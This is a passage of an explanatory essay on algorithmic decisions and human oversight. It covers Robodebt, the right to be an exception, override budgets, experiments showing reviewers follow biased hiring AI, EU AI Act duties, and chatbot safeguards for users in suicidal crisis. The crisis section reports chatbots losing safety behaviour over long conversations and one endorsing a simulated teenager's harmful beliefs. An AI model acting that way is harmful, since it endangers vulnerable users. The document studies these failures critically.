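Cen and Raghavan, who distinguished the four sources of exceptions, propose a legal right that would put the burden of proof back on the decision-maker. Before applying a rule to someone, the decision-maker would have to establish that the person is not an exception to it, taking care in proportion to the possible harm. When the possible harm is serious, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception until it has good reason to think otherwise.

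A person can claim the right without showing that the decision was wrong. Cen and Raghavan imagine a court that sentences people by tossing a coin. Some of the sentences will be correct, but a coin is an unsuitable way to choose any of them. Robodebt similarly wronged even the people who owed money, because the government lacked adequate grounds when it made its claims. Under the settlement, even people who owed at least as much as the government recovered can receive A$1,000 if they show that the unlawful demand caused them a loss.

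Three factors determine how much care a decision needs. Cen and Raghavan wrote about rules that machine learning derives from data, but the factors apply equally to a fixed rule.

**Harm** sets the standard for the other two. Cen and Raghavan give no formula, but a simple version of the idea is that if a wrong decision does harm $H$ and a correct one does good $B$, the decision-maker should act only when the probability $p$ that the rule is right about this person satisfies

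$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

If wrongly demanding A$4,000 from someone on benefits is nine times as bad as failing to recover a real debt of that size, the government should be more than 90% sure that a debt is real before demanding it. In the invented example of 1,000 letters, only 30% of the debts were real. A quick check is enough where a mistake would do the person almost no harm.

**Individualisation** means using the facts of the particular case. Robodebt used an annual income total where the law required fortnightly figures, even though payslips and employers' records contained these. More detail about a person does not always help a learned model, because fewer past cases then match that person.

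**Uncertainty** is what remains after the decision-maker has used those facts. Cen and Raghavan distinguish uncertainty that more information would remove from uncertainty that nothing known at the time can remove, such as whether a student will make the right friends at university. Robodebt's uncertainty was large, but more information could have removed almost all of it, because the earnings were in the past. In the example, the department would have demanded A$6,630 from a person who earned A$26,000 in a year and spent 13 fortnights on benefits, but the true debt could be anything from nothing to A$7,800, depending on when the person earned the money.

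Robodebt is therefore an easy case for the proposal. Predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend is harder, because no document can settle the question. In such cases, respecting the right sometimes means accepting that even the best available prediction is too uncertain to justify the harm of acting on it.

Someone who believes a decision violated the right can contest it in three stages, which Cen and Raghavan adapt from American employment law. The person first shows that the decision-maker neglected one of the factors. The decision-maker can reply that doing better would have taken significant resources or disproportionately harmed others. The person can then defeat that defence by describing a practical alternative. In a challenge to Robodebt, the alternative would have been to check payslips or ask the employer.

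Current law can be much less helpful. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis in 2013 after consulting a secret risk-scoring algorithm. He argued that this denied him an individual sentence, but the state's supreme court rejected the claim, partly because he could have denied or explained the information that went into the score. As with the Robodebt letters, the person with the least access to the method had to find any error. Cen and Raghavan's follow-up, *Outliers Exist*, describes a duty on decision-makers, which would also protect people who never contest a decision.

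### Cost, consistency and favouritism

Cen and Raghavan say that less care is required when the risk of harm is lower, and that excessive cost is a valid defence. This is their answer to an agency that objects that it cannot study each of its 433,000 cases. In an earlier version, *The Right to be an Exception in Data-Driven Decision-Making* (2022), Cen also says that decision-makers can consider the cost to themselves and the effect on other people.

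The defence would have been weak for Robodebt. The two settlements will cost up to A$660 million, or about A$1,500 for each person the government raised a debt against, on top of the refunds. The government could have checked many payslips for less. The defence is harder to judge in other cases, because Cen and Raghavan leave open how to measure harm. An agency that thinks a wrong demand is only a small inconvenience will conclude that it needs to do little checking.

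The new settlement is a good example of individual treatment at a tolerable cost. People who repaid a wrongful debt can take A$1,750 without proving anything further. This fixed sum is also a crude average, but none of them has to accept it. Those whose losses were much larger can choose an individual assessment, which takes longer and needs evidence.

A more serious objection is that case-by-case decisions are inconsistent. Cen acknowledges research suggesting that judges' leniency depends on when they hear a case, and a fixed rule would prevent this. Cen and Raghavan reply with the history of mandatory sentences in the United States. Legislators introduced them partly to make punishment more consistent, but they moved discretion from judges to prosecutors, who could bring excessive charges to obtain guilty pleas. When some states made the death penalty automatic, many juries refused to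 convict. The Supreme Court has required individual consideration in death penalty cases since the 1970s.

This shows that a rigid rule may only move discretion somewhere less visible. It does not show that judges are consistent, so the objection still has some force. But consistency also depends on what the rule compares. Robodebt applied the same formula to everyone, yet it treated two honest people with the same annual income differently if one had earned it steadily and the other in bursts.

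Exceptions can also become favours for people who are articulate or well connected. Cen and Raghavan stress that the test is whether the decision-maker took proper care, and that disliking a decision does not make someone an exception. If the decision-maker has to show proper care in every serious case, a person's skill at pleading should matter less.

Writing exceptions into the rules in advance is another way to limit favouritism, but it helps only people whose circumstances someone has anticipated. According to a review in Jotwell, Kiviat, Greene and Yoon found that the algorithms American landlords use to screen tenants can contain systematic exceptions for people whose past would otherwise disqualify them. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Kiviat asks who is left out because their circumstances were too rare for a room of executives to foresee. Those people still need an official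 who can respond to their case.

### Officials who can rethink a rule

Scholars call social workers, teachers and police officers street-level bureaucrats because they apply general policies to particular people. Alkhatib and Bernstein call an algorithm that takes over such decisions a street-level algorithm. As Saxena and Guha summarise the difference in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an official who meets a new kind of case can reconsider what the policy means before deciding the case, whereas an algorithm decides first, perhaps absurdly, and can improve only later, when it learns from new data.

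An official who sees the payslips of someone who worked for half the year can recognise that the average makes no sense for that person and drop the claim. A learning algorithm would first record the debt. Someone would then have to discover the mistake, label the case correctly and retrain the model. That would come too late for this person, though it might help the next one with uneven earnings if the model received more than annual totals. Robodebt could not learn at all, and the officials who ran it did not change the rule when the tribunal rejected its results.

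Language models weaken part of this argument. Most earlier models accepted only a fixed list of inputs, but a language model can read a letter in which someone explains that they stopped work in December. If the model receives the letter before it makes a decision, it may take the explanation into account, but nobody can guarantee that it will do so correctly.

Officials do not always rethink, either. They need the facts, the time and the authority to depart from the rule. Saxena and Guha studied a child welfare agency for two years. When algorithms disrupted caseworkers' decisions and procedures, the caseworkers had to do extra "repair work" without extra time or resources. An agency that relies on its staff to catch exceptions has to decide how much of their time to give to this work.

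### A limited number of overrides

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, ask how an official should use a limited number of chances to override a rule. In their model, two households need one place in housing. The default rule gives it to the needier household, but sometimes the other would benefit more, and the official can then override the rule. The official has $k$ overrides left for $\tau$ more decisions, including the present one, and should use one now only if the gain from doing so, $\Delta$, is at least

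$$V(\tau-1,\,k) - V(\tau-1,\,k-1)$$

where $V$ is the total benefit the official can expect from the remaining decisions. The difference is the value of entering the next decision with one more override in hand.

With two decisions left and one override, this is the average gain expected from having the override for the second decision. The invented example below compares two offices where that average is the same.

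| | Similar gains | Rare, very large gains |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an override would help | 50% | 50% |
| Gain when it would help | 8 to 12 | 2 in 98% of cases, 402 in 2% |
| Average value of saving the override | 5 | 5 |
| Use it now for | any gain | a gain of 402 |
| Chance of using it now | 50% | 1% |

In the first office, waiting is unlikely to bring a much better opportunity, so the official should use the override as soon as it would help. In the second, the official should usually save it, even though the next case will probably be an ordinary one too, because a small chance of preventing a disaster is worth more than a guaranteed small improvement. The official has less reason to wait as the last decision approaches, and at the final one should use a remaining override for any gain.

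How often the best policy uses an override depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, especially how far the rare large gains exceed the usual ones. Pokharel and colleagues prove that the overall size of the gains has no effect, because making every gain ten times larger also makes waiting ten times more valuable. In their most extreme simulation of the two-decision case, the best policy used its override at the first decision less than 1% of the time.

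The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers there placed households either in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer. They had no formal scoring rule, so the researchers inferred their usual practice with a small decision tree and counted departures from it as overrides. When more households than usual had recently left transitional housing, caseworkers had 19% lower odds of overriding a transitional housing placement in favour of a shelter. The odds of an override in either direction were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

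The first result fits the idea that officials override more readily when they give up less by doing so, but it also fits many other theories of scarcity. The Monday pattern could reflect officials using up a weekly allowance of overrides early, or the different cases that build up over a weekend, and the researchers say their data cannot show which. Some apparent overrides may also be errors in the inferred rule. The records do not measure the gains from overriding, so they cannot show whether the caseworkers chose well. They also contain no example of officials saving overrides for rare emergencies, which the researchers suggest looking for in intensive care.

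The model also conflicts with the right to be an exception. It maximises total benefit, so under it an official in the second office should knowingly leave most people with a decision that could have been better, in case someone in greater need comes later. That may be acceptable for scarce housing, where giving a place to one household takes it from another. But correcting one false debt does not create another, so it is not acceptable when officials demand money that people may not owe.

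A limit on overrides also depends on the rule suiting most people. If an official can override ten decisions a month and the rule is wrong about a hundred people, ninety still get the wrong result even if all ten overrides go to people in that group. For Robodebt, the remedy was to stop using the average as proof.

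## Whether human reviewers correct a biased model

Robodebt raised debts without an official checking each one. The usual way to prevent such failures is to have a person review the system's advice and make the final decision. This is already common in hiring. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies let AI reject job applicants without human review.

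Human review as a safeguard depends on reviewers rejecting a model's bad advice and accepting its good advice. In two large experiments, people did not do this well enough to remove a model's bias.

### What a reviewer has to achieve

Suppose each case has two possible answers and the model gives the wrong one in a share $e$ of cases. A reviewer overrides a share $c$ of the wrong answers, which corrects them, and a share $w$ of the right answers, which spoils them. The final error rate is

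$$e(1-c) + (1-e)\,w$$

so the review reduces errors only if

$$\frac{c}{w} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

If a model is wrong 10% of the time, human review reduces errors only when the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. The required ratio rises as the model becomes more accurate. Out of 1,000 decisions, this model gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of these and overrides 2% of the right answers leaves 68 errors. If the reviewer instead overrides 10% of the right answers, 140 errors remain, which is 40 more than without review.

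Automation bias makes $c$ too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, overlooking problems that the system fails to flag and following its incorrect advice. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, makes $w$ too high because people reject good advice. A reviewer can also spoil a good decision by honest mistake, as when a remote agent told a waiting Waymo car that a school bus's signals were off.

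Experts are susceptible to automation bias too. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure is a share of those errors, so it does not mean that the AI made the clinicians less accurate overall.

### Fair and discriminatory advice in Italy and Germany

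The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested in three steps whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

1. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in the two countries played the part of applicants. They did as many sums as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan that tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back.
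2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do best at each task. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" ones also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.
3. That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Of these professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one.

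The researchers warned the professionals with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, for example with two pluses beside "male" and two minuses beside "female".

The reviewers followed the AI's advice only weakly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they overrode the generic AI, which gave discriminatory advice, no more often than the fair one.

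Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the bias in favour of women disappeared, but the nationality bias did not shrink. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

Advice that people often ignored could still reverse a bias, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over many decisions. Suppose an AI prefers the man in each of 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman, and reviewers who would otherwise choose evenly pick the man 55% of the time. They hire 550 men and 450 women, or 22% more men than women. They have also overridden the AI 450 times, which an auditor could easily mistake for effective oversight.

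Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Their low rate of agreement with the AI supports this. Most of them would also have earned more by following it, since their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. However, the models were trained on these same applicants, so their advice was probably better than an employer could expect for new ones. The payments also gave people a reason to accept discriminatory advice if they thought it would identify better performers.

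The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones. This influence was about as strong with either AI as with no AI, so the fair AI did not stop people from acting on their preferences.

In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the participants explained how they would decide at work. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. The group was small and made up of volunteers, but their answers suggest a reviewer who recognises discrimination may still let it pass if it seems to serve the company's aims.

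### Simulated hiring advice in Washington

People followed biased advice much more closely in the University of Washington experiment. Wilson and colleagues recruited Americans online and analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios from 528 of them. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with CVs of about the same quality. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose that candidate. In every remaining scenario, the participant had chosen two candidates from one group and one from the other.

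The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its bias. They took the moderate level from tests of three real language models, while the severe advice recommended only candidates from one group. These are the results for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner:

| AI's advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
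| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted the AI's bias slightly when it was severe, but not measurably when it was moderate. Even among participants who later rated the AI's advice as poor, severe bias against white candidates reduced the chance that they would favour those candidates for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points.

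These participants did nothing obviously wrong in any single scenario. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so someone who accepted two recommended white men and added one other person made a defensible choice. A moderate bias appears only across many choices, and each participant saw just four scenarios. A recruiter who checks one file at a time has the same problem. Counting outcomes by group, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model, is a better way to find this kind of bias.

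Taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates seemed to help. The test uses reaction times to measure how strongly people link race with status. Participants who took it first chose candidates who went against the stereotype up to 13% more often. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports this as a 13% drop in bias, but the evidence is weaker than that. The order of the two tasks had a significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The study also doesn't report that the test made people follow the AI less closely, so it may only have changed which candidates they preferred.

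### What the simulations leave out

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why one group followed the advice so much more closely. The Europeans were professionals, had pay at stake and knew how their AI treated gender. The Americans mostly had little hiring experience, and the researchers hid the purpose of the study from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

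Neither experiment shows how many real hiring decisions a biased model would change. Recruiters could be more careful in practice because they may face a discrimination claim, have colleagues who can object, and usually meet the candidates before hiring anyone. But a recruiter who has used the same tool for a year may check it less than someone seeing it for the first time. HCAMag quotes Aylin Caliskan, the Washington study's senior author, as saying that privacy concerns make access to real hiring data "almost impossible".

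The experiments also removed one of a human reviewer's main advantages, the ability to find out more. The Joint Research Centre deliberately gave its models and professionals the same facts about each applicant, so the professionals could not telephone a former employer or ask about a gap in a CV. The results are therefore strong evidence against having someone review the same data as the model, but weaker evidence against using a reviewer who can gather more information.

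### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring human oversight can itself do harm. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents and argues that they assume people can tell when to override an algorithm, which most research contradicts. London police, for example, judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. When American judges override risk scores, they often do so to detain people whom the algorithm would release, and they do this more often when the defendant is Black.

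If human reviewers do not correct a model's errors, a rule that requires their review gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a model it would not trust to decide alone, because a person has the final say. Green gives the example of Eric Loomis, in whose case Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult risk scores as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because it would have been the same without the score, but a score that must not change any sentence has no purpose.

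Oversight also shifts blame onto the people who operate the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to buy and adopt such a system bear more responsibility than the officers who operated it.

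Green would not abolish human oversight, but would make agencies justify it in advance. First, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate at all. Some uses would be ruled out however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the answer depends on how far the algorithm has earned trust in rigorous tests and how much the decision requires individual judgement:

| | Little need for judgement | Great need for judgement |
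|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would test them together, first with laypeople and then with the staff who will use the algorithm. It would then publish its case for using the algorithm, and could not use it until the public had reviewed and approved it. Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to stop its welfare model but had no power to block it.

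This puts the burden on the people who can change or cancel the system. However, an agency can write a false justification, as happened when Robodebt went to Cabinet. Publication would have let tribunal members and welfare lawyers challenge it, but only if the published account described what the department actually planned to do.

### When a reviewer adds something

Green's own sources include a counterexample, in which staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. In MASAI, radiologists found six cancers among the mammograms with the lowest AI scores. Reviewers can clearly catch some of a model's errors, so designers need to know what helps them do so.

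To correct a biased model, reviewers need information that the model lacks, such as the payslips in a Robodebt case, or skills that differ from the model's. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews thought their value lay in judging each applicant's circumstances. These judgements can also reflect personal preference, so it makes sense to ask reviewers which fact justifies an override. Allegheny County requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval, though Green says researchers still need to evaluate these rules.

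Reviewers also need time to form their own view. In experiments that Green cites, people worked better with an algorithm if they made a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. The German screening software similarly warned radiologists only after their first judgement. Forming a view first removes some of the time savings that make AI attractive, and an employer who expects a recruiter to check hundreds of files a day is unlikely to get independent judgements.

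Letting reviewers override individual recommendations is not enough if the whole model is biased. Someone must be able to change the model or stop using it, and reviewers must be able to raise concerns with that person without risking their position. The interviewees' reluctance to challenge company guidelines suggests that employers cannot assume reviewers will do so.

Finally, reviewers need feedback. The interviewees complained that they could not find out whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. In hiring, this is difficult because an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done. But the employer could occasionally insert test cases with deliberately wrong advice and compare how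 often reviewers override it with how often they override correct advice. This would give estimates of $c$ and $w$.

Some reasons for oversight do not depend on error rates. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that an AI has no legal personality, so someone else must answer for its decisions. A person can also respond with empathy, as when a teacher learns that a failing student is caring for siblings and extends a deadline. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they do not show that a person who approves a model's recommendations will make them less biased. Green's point about blame also applies if that person had no real power over the result.

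### The duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act legally requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and welfare. It divides responsibility for this oversight between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026).

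Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. As adopted in 2024, it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which providers may achieve through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

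The experimental findings suggest that the duty of awareness is a weak safeguard. The professionals with the generic AI knew that it could lead them to discriminate, could see gender in the grades and were free to choose the other applicant. They met much of what Article 14 requires of an overseer, but discrimination still occurred. Green also cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

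Fail-safe plans suit failures that someone can detect, such as a lost signal or a crashed program. A discriminatory hiring model produces no such fault, because it is working as it was trained to. People could take the work back, but the value of this fallback depends on how fairly they decide without the model. Without AI, the Washington participants treated the groups equally, but the professionals in Italy and Germany did not.

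The word "effectively" in Article 14 may be the part of the Act that best addresses these problems. A regulator could read it as requiring evidence that overseers improve decisions, although the article does not expressly require anyone to measure this. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* turns the article into more practical questions for employers, such as whether the system offers several alternatives instead of one prediction, whether more than one person reviews each case, and whether reviewers' disagreements lead to updates. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for including too little on oversight by the organisation as a whole.

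None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

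A hiring tool that is on the market before December 2027 comes under these duties only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The Omnibus also softened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

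The European Commission must still issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14, 15 and 26. It could use them to ask deployers to test their own reviewers and report the results. The Commission's research centre has shown how to run such tests.

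## Chatbots and the small share of users in crisis

An employer can have a recruiter check each of a hiring model's recommendations, but nobody can read every conversation that people have with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company estimated that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is one user in about 670. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society, so the estimate comes to

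$$800{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0015 = 1{,}200{,}000 \text{ people a week}$$

The number of users had grown to more than 900 million by February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). That would be about 1.35 million people in crisis if the share has not changed. The share may be out of date, but NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used it in September.

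A chatbot could answer everyone in this small group badly and still serve 99.85% of its users well.

### How OpenAI produced its figures

OpenAI defined in detail the signs of risk and what makes a reply good or bad, then used automated detection to estimate how common the signs were in real conversations. It calls the result an initial estimate that may change materially, because small measurement errors matter a lot when the signs are rare.

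Two hypothetical cases show how much detection errors can distort an estimate of the number of users at risk. In the first, 0.10% of users are at risk, and the system detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. In the second, 0.25% are at risk, and the system detects 60% of them and flags nobody wrongly. In both cases, the system flags 0.15% of users, but among 800 million users, the number actually at risk is 800,000 in the first case and two million in the second. OpenAI's post does not give its detection system's error rates.

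OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader judged 91% of the new GPT-5 model's replies acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared replies by hand found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so a model's score depends partly on whose judgement the grader imitates.

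Researchers outside the company have built similar tests. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and invented users whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate. Clinicians rated the conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced each one, and the researchers compared these ratings with a language model's.

### Why the pass rate cannot be multiplied

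It is tempting to multiply the remaining 9% by 1.2 million and conclude that 108,000 people a week get an unacceptable reply. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic, because it chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. If a share $h$ of real crisis conversations is as hard as the test, and the model fails on a share $e$ of the easier ones, then

$$\text{failure rate} = h \times 9\% + (1-h) \times e$$

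If $e$ is 0.5% and each of the 1.2 million people has one conversation, about 11,000 conversations go wrong each week when 5% are hard, and 57,000 when half are. OpenAI has not published $h$ or $e$. It estimates that unacceptable replies in real traffic fell by 65%, but the number of people affected can't be calculated from that without the starting rate.

The 9% figure also does not distinguish between a reply that omits a helpline number and one that encourages suicide, because OpenAI grades each reply on several safety conditions.

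Anthropic's results for its chatbot, Claude, show how strongly a pass rate depends on the test. The company's *Protecting the well-being of our users* reports that its models responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages with a clear risk. In tests with several exchanges, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%.

### Long conversations

Some of this difference would arise even if a model never got worse. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1% over 10 replies and 39% over 500.

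But OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

One reason is that a chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far and tends to stay consistent with its own earlier replies. Anthropic tested this by having its models continue real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 4.1. A long conversation also spreads out the evidence of a crisis. A request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something quite different if the user expressed despair 200 messages earlier or in another chat.

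OpenAI's remedy is the "safety summary", a short factual note about earlier signs of danger, kept for a limited time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. These figures come from internal tests on hard cases. The post gives no starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

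Tests from October 2026 suggest the problem persists. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a language model played a teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. Chatbots recognised the risk in her opening message, but by the eleventh exchange one was suggesting distractions without mentioning her safety or any crisis service. In another conversation, Grok 4.3 gave crisis lines and endorsed her harmful beliefs in the same reply.

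### Safeguards outside the model

Since retraining cannot guarantee a good reply, companies have added other measures. The table describes them mainly as OpenAI and Anthropic use them.

| Measure | What starts it | What follows | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Signs of self-harm in a conversation | A banner, a blocked reply or another measure below | A needless banner or a blocked harmless reply | The measures that rely on it do not start |
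| Routing | Signs of acute distress | A reasoning model takes over | A slower, perhaps more guarded reply | The ordinary model carries on |
| Crisis line | Talk of suicide | The chatbot shows a local helpline | Mild annoyance | The user may not learn of the helpline |
| Age check | A stated age or other clues | Teenage settings, or a closed account | An adult loses features or access | A child gets the adult product |
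| Parental alert | Acute distress on a linked teenager's account | A parent gets a notification | Family conflict and lost trust | The parent stays unaware |
| Trusted contact | A serious concern about an enrolled adult | A chosen person gets a short message | Embarrassment and lost privacy | The chosen person stays unaware |
| Human review | A flag from the classifier | A trained person decides whether to send an alert | A stranger reads a private conversation | No alert goes out |

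Classifiers are small models that scan conversations for signs of danger. OpenAI did not always use them for this purpose. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence, not self-harm or distress. In August 2025 the company said its classifiers had let some harmful content through because they underestimated its severity.

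How a company can respond to flags depends on how many are wrong. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of the 1.2 million people and wrongly flags 1% of the other 799 million users. It would correctly flag about 1.1 million people and wrongly flag 8 million, so only 12% of its flags would be right. That is tolerable if a flag only triggers a helpline banner, which wrongly flagged users can ignore. But if the company messaged a relative after every flag, it would send about 8 million false alarms a week. Checking every flag first, at five minutes each, would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers. Alerts to relatives therefore need a stricter threshold than banners, but a stricter threshold misses more people in crisis.

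**Routing** passes a sensitive conversation to another model. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had started sending some conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, because it applied safety guidelines more consistently. That is a good reason to expect better replies, but OpenAI retrained its default model at around the same time, and its published results do not separate the effects of the two changes.

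**Crisis lines** have the best evidence behind them, although it concerns the counselling rather than the chatbot's referral. Anthropic tells users that studies consistently show crisis counselling reduces distress, but this does not establish how many people call after seeing a banner. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a direct introduction to the next carer worked significantly better than an electronic referral.

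Chatbots also differ in how reliably they refer people to help. Common Sense Media (2026), an American advocacy group for children, found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers tried to change the subject. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help, a problem that better detection alone would not solve.

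**Age checks** determine who gets the protections for teenagers. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18. If someone says they are younger, a classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic closes the account if the user is confirmed to be a minor. The company was also developing a classifier for subtler signs of age. Its post gives no error rates, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that children can often misstate their age.

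**Parental alerts** did badly in an outside test. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, a Common Sense Media project, used more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teenage version of ChatGPT in August 2026. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports a wider count of two alerts from 450 prompts, and says OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

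Several prompts can belong to one conversation, and not every prompt need warrant an alert, so two alerts for 450 prompts does not mean that the system misses 99.6% of crises. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is harder to dismiss, because even if a single fault caused all of it, a parent who has just linked an account would be relying on that part of the system.

**Trusted contacts** extend alerts to adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the procedure.

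1. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If the monitoring system detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
3. Trained reviewers look at the case, if possible within an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact gets a brief message that gives the general reason and no transcript.

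The design is careful, but it helps only people who have signed up. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had a colleague who opened a new account. When the reporter asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. The company also said that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who is already in distress. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the ideal would be to offer it to everyone before an emergency.

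Human review protects people from wrongful alerts but also delays warranted ones. Even an hour's delay, which is fast for a company with hundreds of millions of users, is slow for someone in immediate danger. Reviewers can also fall behind, as Waymo's remote agents did in the blackout. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

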